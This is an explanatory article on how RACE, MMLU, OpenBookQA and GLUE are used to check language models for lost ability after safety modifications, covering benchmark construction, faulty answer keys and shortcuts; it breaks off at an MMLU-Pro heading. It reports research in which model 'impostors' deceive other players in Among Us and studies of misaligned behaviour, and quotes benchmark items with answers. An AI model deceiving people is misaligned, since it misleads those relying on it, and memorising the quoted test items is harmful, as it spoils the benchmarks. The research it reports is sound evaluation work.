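# RACE, MMLU, OpenBookQA and GLUE: what they measure and how they are used to check a modified language model for damage

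## What is a damage check, and why are these four tests used for it?

RACE, MMLU, OpenBookQA and GLUE are four collections of test questions for language models, published between 2017 and 2020. They cover reading, academic knowledge, elementary science and the meaning of sentences, and a computer can grade all of them. Researchers first used them to compare language models. AI safety researchers now also use them for damage checks. In a damage check, researchers test a model before and after changing it to make it safer, more honest or more obedient, to see whether it has lost general ability.

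*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) shows why a damage check is useful. The paper tests ways to make Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, more honest. It measures honesty with MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states as its belief. The unmodified model answered honestly 53.6% of the time. Steer-to-Target-Projection ("target steering") raised this to 81.2% but lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%. A gentler variant, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection ("mirror steering"), raised honesty to 75.5% and lowered MMLU accuracy only to 78.9%. A reader would pick target steering from the honesty scores alone, but most readers who also saw the MMLU scores would probably pick mirror steering.

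The MMLU loss also makes the honesty result harder to interpret. In a further experiment, the team had copies of the model play Among Us, a game in which a few impostors win by deceiving the other players, the crewmates. When the researchers steered only the impostors toward honesty, the crewmates' share of wins rose from about 49% to about 95% under target steering and about 80% under mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they say, neither technique causes measurable loss of capability, but their own MMLU figure for target steering contradicts this. An impostor that has become worse at everything will lose more games even if it is no more honest. Mirror steering lowered the MMLU score by only about three points, so honesty probably explains much of the effect. The win rates don't show how much of the extra gain under target steering comes from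 honesty and how much from damage.

### The comparison

A damage check compares a model before and after a change. The researcher gives both versions the same items in the same prompt, grades them in the same way and subtracts one score from the other. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's score from the modified model's, so damage appears as a negative number. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the other way round and calls a positive difference forgetting. With either method, averaging the results across tests lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, avoids this by counting any improvement as zero before averaging, and also reports the largest single decline.

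Everything except the modification has to stay fixed, because a different selection of questions or a reworded prompt can also change the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) drew 300 MMLU questions once and reused them for every model and training method they tried. They also measured each original model themselves. A published score for the same model would have come from other questions and perhaps another prompt.

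Researchers run the comparison to learn how much ability a model loses when a modification works, and to rule out that the modification only seems to work because the model has become weaker, which is the difficulty with the Among Us result. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which compares several training interventions by how much misaligned behaviour the resulting models show, explicitly gives the second reason. It uses eight tests of reasoning and knowledge to verify that degraded ability does not explain the differences in misalignment. Scores on most of the eight lay in a narrow band. The paper concludes that a catastrophic loss of ability is not an obvious confounder, which is about as much as such a result can support.

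### Four ways to modify a model

Preference training teaches a model from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Researchers call any general ability the model loses in such training the alignment tax.

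Model editing has a much narrower aim. The editor changes a few of the model's weights, the numerical values set during training, so that the model states a different fact, such as the name of a new head of government. The edit may also disrupt whatever else those weights contributed to.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, certain knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. A damage check has to separate this intended loss from any unintended loss.

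Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and instead alters its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model runs. The simplest version adds a fixed direction to the activations, multiplied by a strength that the researcher chooses. Herbster and colleagues found their honesty direction by comparing the activations behind honest and dishonest answers to the same user prompts. Damage tends to grow with the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that MMLU scores fall as steering toward the concept "evil" gets stronger.

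### Items, accuracy and chance

All these tests are made up of items. An item is either a question with its answer options, or a sentence or pair of sentences with its correct label. Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, so a model that answers 240 of 300 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

The chance level is the score a model would be expected to get by guessing. It is 25% for a question with four options, as in MMLU, and 50% for a choice between two labels that occur equally often. A drop in score is proportionally larger when measured against the margin above chance. Target steering took 16.4 points off an MMLU score of 82.2%, which is about a fifth of the score but closer to three tenths of the 57.2 points above chance. Herbster and colleagues also tried uniform steering, which adds the same push to every activation, and at high strengths toward compassion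 it lowered MMLU accuracy to below 25%. A model that had lost only its knowledge would guess and score near chance. A score clearly below chance suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers, or that something pulls it systematically toward wrong ones.

Luck affects individual questions too. A model that guesses on a question both before and after a modification may be right the first time and wrong the second without having lost anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore estimates how many right-to-wrong changes guessing alone would produce and subtracts that estimate from the observed number.

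Papers also state whether a test was zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, or few-shot, with a few solved examples at the start that can show the model the expected form of the answer. Either works for a damage check as long as both models are tested the same way. If the original model was given five solved examples and the modified model was given none, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the effect of the examples.

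### Why these tests

Each of the four tests measures a different ability. RACE measures reading comprehension, with questions about a passage the model is given. OpenBookQA measures how well the model applies simple science to everyday situations. MMLU measures academic knowledge across 57 subjects. GLUE measures how well the model judges sentences, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

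Ding and colleagues use these four tests to look for side effects of steering. Other teams choose different sets, and MMLU recurs most often. *ADELIE* (2024), a project to train models to extract information from text, included MMLU and OpenBookQA among its checks for an alignment tax. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs MMLU with SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and adds a mathematics test. Chen and colleagues combine MMLU with school mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. The four tests are not an agreed standard, but they cover a reasonable spread of abilities, which is useful because damage can be uneven. One steering method in Ding and colleagues' work cut a small Llama model's RACE score by about 20 points while its GLUE score rose by almost four.

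The reasons for using such tests are mostly practical, and the first is that they take little labor or computing. Grading means comparing the model's choice with an answer key, so nobody has to read essays or use a second model to judge them. This matters because researchers repeat the check often. Chen and colleagues had automated research agents propose training methods, and reran all the capability tests on every model the agents submitted. They kept the set small enough to finish within minutes on one graphics processor. However, some tests take more computing than others. Yang and colleagues, who compared 23 methods and had 500 concepts to steer toward, ran MMLU for all 500 concepts but limited SuperGLUE to 50 because they counted it among the compute-heavy tests.

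The known chance level also helps, because it gives the scale a floor that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Published scores help researchers check their set-up. If the original model scores far below them, the researcher has probably made a mistake and can find it before testing anything else. Shared tests also let readers compare one modification with another, which they often cannot do now. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent methods for keeping a model safe while users train it further, and found that over 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method shared. Their toolkit includes zero-shot MMLU accuracy as one of its two measures of usefulness.

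Other ready-made software includes DeepEval, a library that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* used to run MMLU, and Inspect, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used to run its eight tests. Standard software removes many small choices about prompts and grading that would otherwise differ between laboratories.

The last reason for using these tests is that their content is far from the behaviour the researcher wants to change. Suppose someone trains a model to admit its mistakes. Its score on questions about admitting mistakes should change, but greater honesty should not affect its answer to a question about photosynthesis. If accuracy on such questions falls, the training has had an effect the researcher did not intend. An unrelated test can therefore serve as a control, and both Ding and colleagues and Kim and colleagues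 require their capability tests to have no overlap with the data that define the target behaviour.

The loss under target steering shows what an unrelated test can catch. Target steering draws a boundary between activations typical of honest answers and those typical of dishonest ones, and moves any activation on the dishonest side to a fixed point well inside the honest side. In Llama-3.3-70B, activations from ordinary questions fell on the boundary or on the dishonest side, so target steering kept correcting text that had nothing wrong with it. Mirror steering corrects each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it disturbed these ordinary cases much less. Target steering looked better on MASK, which consists of situations that invite a lie, but its over-correction showed up on material unrelated to lying.

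A test can be more or less remote from what a modification is meant to change, depending on the modification. MMLU includes a section on virology, which is as good a control as any other section for a model trained to be polite. But if a model was made to forget dangerous biology, a lower virology score may be partly what the researcher wanted.

### Ranking models and detecting loss

All four tests were first used to rank models, but they are now dated for that purpose. Ranking requires a hard test, because once every leading model answers nearly all the items correctly, the remaining differences are little help in telling which is better. Researchers then move on to harder tests.

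A damage check compares a modified model only with the original, so the useful items are those that the original gets right and a damaged version would get wrong. A model that scores 82% on a four-option test can lose 57 points before it reaches chance. If it scores 30% on a harder test, it can lose only five, and even severe damage could be indistinguishable from noise. A test hard enough to challenge the most capable models can therefore be worse for this use, particularly since much of the research concerns small models. Chen and colleagues, who worked mainly with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, had this problem with their mathematics test. Accuracy collapsed when such models had to give a final answer without any working, which would have left the check unable to detect a real regression, so the researchers let them write out their steps.

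Easy items can also miss damage. A model may score the right option far above the others, and that gap can shrink a lot without lowering accuracy, which falls only when another option scores higher.

The number of questions also limits how small a drop a test can detect. Chen and colleagues used 300 MMLU questions and 200 from each of their two other tests, so they could reliably reject a modified model only when its score had fallen by roughly 11 to 13 points. They say their check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

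## What do RACE and OpenBookQA ask of a model?

RACE and OpenBookQA questions both have four options and one correct answer, so a model that guesses should score about 25% on either. Each RACE question comes with a passage of a few hundred words, which should contain what the model needs to answer it. An OpenBookQA question is usually a single short sentence, and the model has to supply the science and everyday knowledge itself. A model that has lost some of its science knowledge but can still read should therefore lose more accuracy on OpenBookQA than on RACE. If it has trouble using text from earlier in the prompt, its RACE score should fall more.

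In practice the division is less clean. A model can answer many RACE questions without the passage, and many OpenBookQA questions without the science.

### RACE

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English exams that teachers in China had written for pupils aged 12 to 18. They collected about 138,000 passages and 520,000 questions from three public websites, then removed duplicates, passages with images or tables, and questions that did not have exactly four options. They also removed questions containing "underlined" or "paragraph", because the formatting these words referred to had been lost. One website stored its answers as images, so the team ran two text-recognition programs on them and kept only the answers on which both agreed. This left 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions.

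The middle-school part is for ages 12 to 15 and the high-school part for ages 15 to 18. Lai and colleagues set aside about 5% of each part for testing: 1,436 middle-school questions on 362 passages and 3,498 high-school questions on 1,045 passages. Most of the rest is training material. High-school passages average about 353 words, compared with 231 for middle-school passages, and use a much larger vocabulary. The texts are still simpler than news stories or Wikipedia articles because the pupils were learning English as a foreign language.

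Earlier large reading tests took their answers directly from the passage, so a program could often find the right one by searching the passage for words from the question. The answer options in RACE don't have to use the passage's wording. To find out what RACE questions demand, Lai and colleagues gave 500 of them to crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online. Two workers answered each question and sorted it into one of five types.

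| Question type | What the reader has to do | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Find the wording of the question in the passage | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% |
| Paraphrasing | Recognise one sentence that expresses the same thing in other words | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | Infer the answer from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | Combine information from several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% |
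| Insufficient or ambiguous | Nothing works: the passage gives no answer, or more than one | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

About 59% of RACE questions require some inference, compared with about 20% of those in SQuAD, a well-known reading test built from Wikipedia articles.

One passage tells a story about the origin of the postage stamp. It is set in an English village some 150 years ago, when the receiver of a letter had to pay for it. A mailman offers a letter to a young woman named Alice, who looks at the envelope, hands it back and says she cannot afford it. A gentleman pays for her. Alice then explains that she no longer needs the letter, because her fiancé had told her he would mark the envelope with a cross if he was well and a circle if he had found work in London. The gentleman, Sir Rowland Hill, goes on to propose cheap postage paid by the sender.

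One question asks why Alice handed the letter back. The options are that she did not know whose letter it was, had no money for the postage, received the letter but did not want to open it, or already knew what was in it. The correct answer is the last one. A program that matches words would choose the option about money, because Alice gives the mailman almost exactly that reason. To reach the correct answer, a reader has to notice that she studied the envelope first, connect this with her later explanation of the signs, and conclude that the money was an excuse. A strict reader could object that the story does not rule out Alice being short of money as well.

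Other questions ask for the best title, the author's attitude, or a little arithmetic, such as how many hours a park is open from 8 am to 5 pm. RACE therefore tests more than reading. *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023) cites a 2019 count by Sun and others in which 82% of RACE questions needed some kind of world knowledge. That count treated handling negation and recognising paraphrases as world knowledge, so the share of questions that need outside facts must be smaller.

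### Human scores and faulty questions in RACE

The crowd workers answered 85.1% of the middle-school questions and 69.4% of the high-school questions correctly, or 73.3% when weighted by the size of the two parts. Lai and colleagues could not be sure that every worker had read the long passages carefully, so they estimated an upper limit by going through the questions. They found that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer.

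The RACE paper calls this figure the ceiling human performance, and its abstract compares it with the 43% that a leading model reached in 2017. The 94.5% is the share of valid questions, which is roughly what a perfect reader could score, and no person actually achieved it. On the high-school part, the workers scored 69.4%, which probably understates what a careful adult could do.

The ceiling may also be too high. *STARC* (Berzak and Malmaud, 2020), which introduces its own reading test, reports that human judges unanimously found no unique correct answer for 18% of RACE questions, while Lai and colleagues' count implies 5.5%. If the larger figure is right, a perfect reader could be sure of answering only about 82% correctly, and would have to guess on the rest.

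Zyrianova and colleagues made the most detailed inspection. They examined the high-school test questions, except for a few kinds that their method could not handle, such as questions about vocabulary or the structure of a text. Of the remaining 3,424 questions, 1,326 had no severe fault, and only 200 had no fault of any kind in the passage, the question or the options.

Zyrianova and colleagues define severe errors broadly. They include questions that a reader can answer without the passage and options that overlap so that more than one may be right, but also misspellings, grammatical errors and missing spaces between words. One such error in a passage counts against every question on that passage. In 1,203 cases the question and its options had no errors, but the passage contained a severe one. A model can usually understand a passage despite a misspelt word, so the inspection does not show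 that more than half of the answers are unreliable. The faults in the options are more worrying. Zyrianova and colleagues found overlapping options in 283 questions, and inconsistencies between the passage and the options in 41.

Bad questions matter less when checking a modified model for damage than when measuring how well a model reads. The same misspellings and wrong answer keys affect both the original and the modified model, so much of their effect disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Bad questions still make the check somewhat less sensitive. If two options are equally defensible, a small change in the model can switch its answer from one to the other, which changes the score for reasons unrelated to reading comprehension.

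### OpenBookQA

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov et al., 2018) modelled OpenBookQA on exams in which students may consult a textbook. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, for instance that metals conduct electricity. A fact from the list is generally not enough to answer a question. To answer the one in the paper's title, a reader also has to know that suits of armor are made of metal.

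Crowd workers wrote the OpenBookQA questions. Each worker received a random fact from the book, thought of a second, everyday fact that could combine with it, and drew a conclusion from the two. The worker turned the conclusion into a question with one correct and three incorrect options. Two simple programs then tried to answer it. One searched a collection of texts for relevant sentences, and the other measured how strongly words are associated with each other. If either program found the right answer, the worker had to edit the question and try again.

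Five other workers then tried to answer each question, and the team kept it only if at least four succeeded. This removed 2,183 of the 8,140 questions, leaving 5,957. Of these, 500 form the test set, 500 form a development set for tuning a system before the final test, and 4,957 are for training. An expert at the institute also checked the test and development sets.

The team also tried to keep the options from giving away the answer. Its software rejected options containing words such as "not" or "except" and required the four options to be similar in length. It shuffled the options at the end, which was necessary because the writers had put the correct answer first in 69% of the questions.

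In one OpenBookQA example, the question is which of four things would let the most heat travel through, and the options are a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy and a cotton hat. The fact from the book is that metal is a thermal conductor. The everyday knowledge is that steel is a metal and that heat travels through thermal conductors. The answer is the spoon, because the other three things are not metal. A model can get this wrong because it lacks the fact about metals, doesn't connect steel with metal, or has both pieces but doesn't combine them, and the wrong answer doesn't show which of these happened.

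Mihaylov and colleagues put human accuracy on the OpenBookQA test set at 91.7%. To get this figure, they took the accuracy of the five workers who had screened each question and subtracted three points to allow for sampling error. The same answers had decided which questions were kept, which could have made the figure too high, so they collected new answers to 100 of the test questions and found an accuracy of 91.6%. Unlike the 94.5% for RACE, this is a measured human score.

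Mihaylov and colleagues also measured how much a small neural network of the time improved when given the missing knowledge. Comparable networks without any added knowledge scored about 50% on the test set. The network reached 55.8% when given the science fact from which the writer had started, and 76.9% when also given the writer's everyday fact. The larger gain from the everyday fact suggests that most of the difficulty lay in connecting the science to the situation. However, the everyday facts varied in quality, and some were more complete than they should have been, so part of this gain may have come from facts that nearly gave the answer.

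Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 OpenBookQA training questions and found that 21 did not need the science fact they were meant to depend on. One asks what clouds are like on a rainy day, and the answer is gray. Its writer started from the fact that clouds produce rain, but anyone who has seen a rainy sky can answer it. For the other 79, the most common extra knowledge needed was a property of some object, such as what it is made of, followed by simple classifications, such as that granite is a rock.

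### What evaluation software runs today

A RACE score reported in a paper often covers only part of RACE, depending largely on the software used. The non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains a widely used program for testing language models, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The harness uses EleutherAI's own copy of the data, *race* on the sharing site Hugging Face, which contains only the high-school test set. This copy has about 1,050 rows, which matches the number of passages (1,045) and not the number of questions (3,498), so the harness probably scores one question per passage.

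A score on this version would be based on about a thousand questions, all from the harder, high-school part. Only 11% of the high-school questions are word matching, so the score would depend more on inference than a score on the whole test. Small drops are harder to detect with fewer questions, but taking one question from each passage partly compensates, because a model that misunderstands a passage loses one question instead of four or five.

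Researchers who write their own tests make similar choices. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also took one question per passage from the high-school part of RACE, and used only passages of at least 200 words. They were studying whether one model can predict if another will answer correctly. Their main warning is that a program that compares the probabilities of fixed options returns a number even when the model was about to write something else.

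Other packages run RACE differently. Inspect Evals' *RACE-H*, written for the Inspect software, also uses the high-school part and has the model choose one of the four options. The EvalScope toolkit covers both school levels and all 4,934 test questions. Its prompt contains three solved examples and an instruction to think step by step before giving a letter. This version measures something broader than the other versions, because a model that has become worse at judging answers immediately may still work out the right one in writing.

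Different versions of RACE can give very different scores. In *Why is the score for RACE so low?*, scinerd68, a user of a public leaderboard, pointed out that the leaderboard's best RACE score was 49%, although the developers of Orca 2 had reported about 80% for their model. The leaderboard's maintainers replied that they used the harness's version of the test. Orca 2 is a Microsoft model from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, about the size used in much alignment research. The prompt and the scoring method probably account for most of the gap, since it would be surprising if one small model read so much better than every model on the leaderboard. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between models.

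Either version works for a damage check, but a model that scores 49% can fall only 24 points before it reaches chance (25%), while one that scores 80% can fall 55.

OpenBookQA has a simpler ambiguity, which is whether the model sees the science fact behind each question. The main version on Hugging Face contains the question, the options and the answer key, but not the fact. Another version, called "additional", includes it. Software that loads the main version, as the EleutherAI harness appears to do, makes the test closed-book despite its name. The model then has to recall that metal conducts heat as well as apply that fact to a spoon.

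OpenBookQA is useful for damage checks because a loss of elementary knowledge can lower the score. But a drop can be hard to explain, since the model may have lost either the fact or the ability to use it. A researcher who sees a drop could test the original and modified models again with the facts supplied. If the gap between their scores closes, the modified model had probably lost facts or become worse at recalling them. If the gap remains, the modified model more likely has trouble applying them.

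### Right answers without reading

Berzak and Malmaud report that machines can correctly guess the answers to 47% of RACE questions without seeing the passage, which is 22 points above chance. This may be partly because general knowledge is enough for some questions. For example, two questions about the Alice story ask where the first postage stamp was made and who thought of using stamps. Both answers are in the passage, but a 

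model could also get them from general knowledge about the Penny Black, the British stamp of 1840. In other questions, the incorrect options may be implausible whatever the passage contains.

Shortcuts are just as common in OpenBookQA. Mihaylov and colleagues trained one network without the questions. It learned only which options were plausible answers to a science question, which let it reject options like flying cats, and it scored 49.6% on the test set. A second network looked for the odd one out among the four options and scored 50.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 48% for such systems, but its results table has the higher figures.) A third network compared the question with each option, without outside knowledge, and also scored 50.2%, so using the question barely helped.

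The odd-one-out method works because good wrong answers are hard to invent. According to Mihaylov and colleagues, writers generally start with the correct option and then add three wrong ones, which tend to resemble each other. The steel spoon question may be an example. The jeans and the hat are clothes, the hat and the candy both have "cotton" in their names, and the spoon is the only hard object. Someone who knew nothing about heat could answer correctly by picking the object that differs most from the others.

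The screening during question writing did not prevent this, because it targeted a different shortcut. Neither screening program looked for patterns among the options, so those patterns remained. The search program that the writers had to defeat scores zero on the finished test by design, and several older science-question systems that worked in a similar way did worse than guessing, with one scoring 17.9%. On the development set, however, the networks without outside knowledge all answered the same 34.4% of the questions correctly, far more than independent guesses would produce.

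Shortcuts make a damage check less sensitive, because a model can lose the ability the test is meant to measure and still answer many questions correctly. Suppose a model scores 80% on RACE with the passages and 47% without them. If a modification makes it ignore the passage on one question in ten, it will still get about 47% of those questions right, and its overall score will fall by 3.3 points. If it could only guess on those questions, it would get 25% of them right, and its score would fall by 5.5 points. A model that couldn't use the passages at all would still score 47%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

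The problem is worse when the starting score is low. If a model scores 49% with the passages and could reach 47% without them, a complete loss of reading ability would lower its score by only two points. Berzak and Malmaud's figure comes from a different set-up, though, and a model that has never practised on RACE questions may guess less well, so the best model on that leaderboard may still have been reading the passages. The same caution applies to OpenBookQA, where the networks that found the shortcuts had trained on almost 5,000 of its questions. A general-purpose model tested zero-shot has not had that practice, although it has probably read enough to recognise some implausible answers.

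Researchers can measure this by also running RACE without the passages, on both the original and the modified model. The gap between a model's scores with and without the passages shows how much it gains from reading. If the original model scores 80% with the passages and 47% without, and the modified model scores 78% and 55%, the gain from reading has fallen by 10 points, from 33 to 23, but the ordinary score has fallen by only two because better guessing offsets the rest. The equivalent test for OpenBookQA is to show the model the four options without the question.

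## What do the 57 subjects of MMLU test?

MMLU questions have four options and one correct answer, like those in RACE and OpenBookQA, but they cover a much wider range of subjects. One is about the properties of the lanthanide elements, another about the tax penalty an American employee owes, and another about why the Maya civilisation declined. Most come without a passage, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

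*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students collected the questions by hand from free online material. The sources included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Some fields appear at several levels, with separate subjects for elementary, high school and college mathematics.

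MMLU has 15,908 questions. Five per subject serve as solved examples, about 1,500 are for tuning a system, and the rest form the test set. The MMLU paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released version, which researchers use, has 14,042. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of every subject in the released version. These sizes give the following totals for the four subject groups that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

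| Group | Subjects | Test questions | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | Professional law (1,534), moral scenarios (895) |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 19 | 3,153 | Elementary mathematics (378), high school biology (310) |
| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | Professional psychology (612), high school psychology (545) |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | Miscellaneous (783), nutrition (306) |

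Every subject has at least 100 test questions, and ten have exactly 100. Professional law and moral scenarios together make up more than half of the humanities questions, so a lower humanities score may have little to do with history or philosophy. The weight of the large subjects in the overall score depends on how the scores are averaged.

The usual prompt names the subject, shows its five solved examples and then gives the question. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability, so it writes no working. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them.

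### Recalling and calculating

One MMLU question is how many chromosomes human somatic cells (the ordinary cells of the body) contain. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. Answering correctly requires one memorised fact and enough attention to tell chromosomes from pairs of chromosomes.

A college biology question needs much more. In a population, one person in 400 has a cancer that develops only in people with two copies of a recessive gene variant. The population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, so a person's two copies of the gene are like two independent draws from all the copies in the population. The question is what share of people carry the variant but are not expected to develop the cancer, and the options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

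If *q* is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, then a fraction *q*² of people have two copies of the variant. Since *q*² is 1/400, *q* is 1/20, and the normal version makes up the other 19/20. A carrier has one copy of each. The variant can come from either parent, so the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. Someone who forgets to double the product gets 19/400, and someone who stops at *q* gets 20/400. The model has to recall the rule and apply it in several steps without writing anything down.

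A model can know a rule and still fail to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete a description of the order of operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects involved a lot of mathematics or calculation, and it did better on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). Models have since become much better at arithmetic, but a modification could still damage calculation and leave recall intact, or the reverse, and the average score would not show which had happened.

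Some subjects test other skills. Many history questions quote a document and ask what can be inferred from it, which is close to the reading comprehension in RACE. A moral scenarios question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. Each option gives a verdict on both, and the correct one here is "Not wrong, Wrong". The moral judgement is easy, but the model also has to match a pair of verdicts to a letter. This format greatly lowered the score of UnifiedQA, the other main model in the 2020 study. A modified model that loses accuracy on moral scenarios may therefore have trouble with the format while its moral judgement is unchanged.

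### The human scores

Crowd workers without specialist training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, less than ten points above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% without testing a group of experts. For subjects based on a real exam, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such score, they made an educated guess.

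The 89.8% is roughly the score of a panel with a top candidate for each subject. No single person is likely to reach it, and a model that scores 90% may still be well below the specialists in some subjects. Neither human figure matters much for a damage check.

### One ability or several

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether MMLU's 57 subjects measure 57 different kinds of knowledge. The study used the individual answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions, taken from the archive of a public leaderboard for open models. It covered 56 of the subjects, leaving out "miscellaneous" because its questions have too little in common.

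Across the models, the correlation between accuracy in one subject and accuracy in another ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly, so a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others.

Xie and colleagues then fitted a model from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and admissions tests. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

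P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*θ + *d*)).

Here θ is the language model's ability in the subject and *d* is the easiness of the question. The discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If *a* is zero, strong and weak models are equally likely to get the question right, so the answer gives no information about ability. The method also estimates a general ability for each model, choosing the general abilities to be as close as possible, on average, to the abilities in the 56 subjects. It then pulls each model's subject estimates toward its general one, using tests on held-out answers to decide how strongly.

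In 40 of the 56 subjects, the ranking of models by subject ability correlated above 0.98 with their ranking by general ability. The method makes such agreement more likely, but the raw correlations are also high without it. The clearest exception was college mathematics, at 0.442, followed by global facts at 0.697. Abstract algebra, machine learning, high school mathematics and moral scenarios also had lower correlations, between 0.84 and 0.91.

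Noise may partly explain why some subjects don't follow the general ranking of models. College mathematics and global facts have only 100 questions each, so a few lucky guesses can change a model's rank. However, medical genetics also has 100 questions and follows the general ranking closely, while moral scenarios doesn't follow it despite having 895. Mathematical ability in particular seems partly separate from what most MMLU subjects have in common.

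The main difficulty in using these correlations for damage checks is that they describe differences between models. Larger or better-trained models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to make scores on the subjects rise and fall together. A modification to one model could still harm a single subject. About 98% of the models in the data are community-modified versions of a fairly small number of originals, but the study does not compare each version with its original. Half of the models whose size is known have around 7 billion parameters, and the pattern may be different in much larger ones.

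The overall MMLU score is a reasonable measure of broad damage because most subjects contribute to the same general signal, but it is poor at detecting damage to mathematics alone. A researcher who expects such damage should report the mathematical subjects separately or add a mathematics test.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Gema and colleagues checked how many MMLU questions are faulty. Fourteen experts examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, looking for the original source where possible. They recorded whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key matched it. The resulting set of 5,700 labelled questions is called MMLU-Redux.

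The team estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, after adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects. The most common problem is unclear questions (2.47% of all questions), followed by questions with more than one correct answer (1.54%) and questions with the wrong answer in the key (1.42%). The rest have confusing options or no correct answer.

Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions examined and a wrong answer key in 33. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions and college chemistry had 25. In some chemistry questions, the software that extracted the text turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. One formal logic question has a formula marked as correct and the same formula without its redundant brackets marked as incorrect.

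Professional law has a lower error rate, 18%, but it has so many questions that about 280 are probably faulty, or three in ten of all the faulty questions in MMLU. Part of the problem is that the questions are based on American law but don't specify it. Whether a question is faulty can be a matter of judgement. Three annotators who checked the same questions agreed almost perfectly on formal logic but only fairly well on virology and human sexuality.

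Such errors can distort a ranking. On all the virology questions, the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60%, close enough that a few wrong answer keys could change their order. On only the questions without errors, they scored between 86% and 93%, and the order did change. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from eighth to joint first. (The paper gives its original rank as 16th, but that rank comes from a longer list of models.)

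As with RACE, much of the effect of bad keys cancels out in a damage check, but what remains can raise a damaged model's score. Suppose the original model knows the true answer to every question that has a wrong key, and so gets no points for these questions. If a modification reduces it to guessing, it will match the wrong key a quarter of the time and gain points. Over the whole of MMLU this gain would be about 0.4 points, which is negligible beside the loss on the other questions.

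Errors in the answer key would matter within virology. Leaving aside the other faults, a model that knew every answer would score about 67% against the existing key. If it lost that knowledge and guessed, it would score 25%, so the drop would be 42 points instead of 75. Researchers who use the virology score to check whether a model has forgotten dangerous biology are therefore relying on one of the least reliable parts of the test. They could limit the comparison to the virology questions that MMLU-Redux marks as sound, but there are only 43.

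Xie and colleagues found a larger group of unhelpful questions in the leaderboard data. They estimated a discrimination of zero for 2,589 questions, or 19.6% of those they studied. The models answered only 17.1% of these correctly on average, compared with 64.5% of the rest, and stronger models did slightly worse on them than weaker ones. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, because a strong model would pick the true answer and lose the point. Virology, college chemistry, formal logic and professional law all contain many such questions and also have high error rates in MMLU-Redux. High school mathematics contains many too, but Gema and colleagues found only one faulty question in 100 there. Many of these questions are probably too hard for small models, or have a wrong option that most models pick.

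Since 17.1% is below chance, a typical model from the leaderboard would improve on these questions if it lost all its knowledge and guessed. The improvement would offset only a small part of the drop in its overall score, about 1.5 points.

### What MMLU-Pro changed

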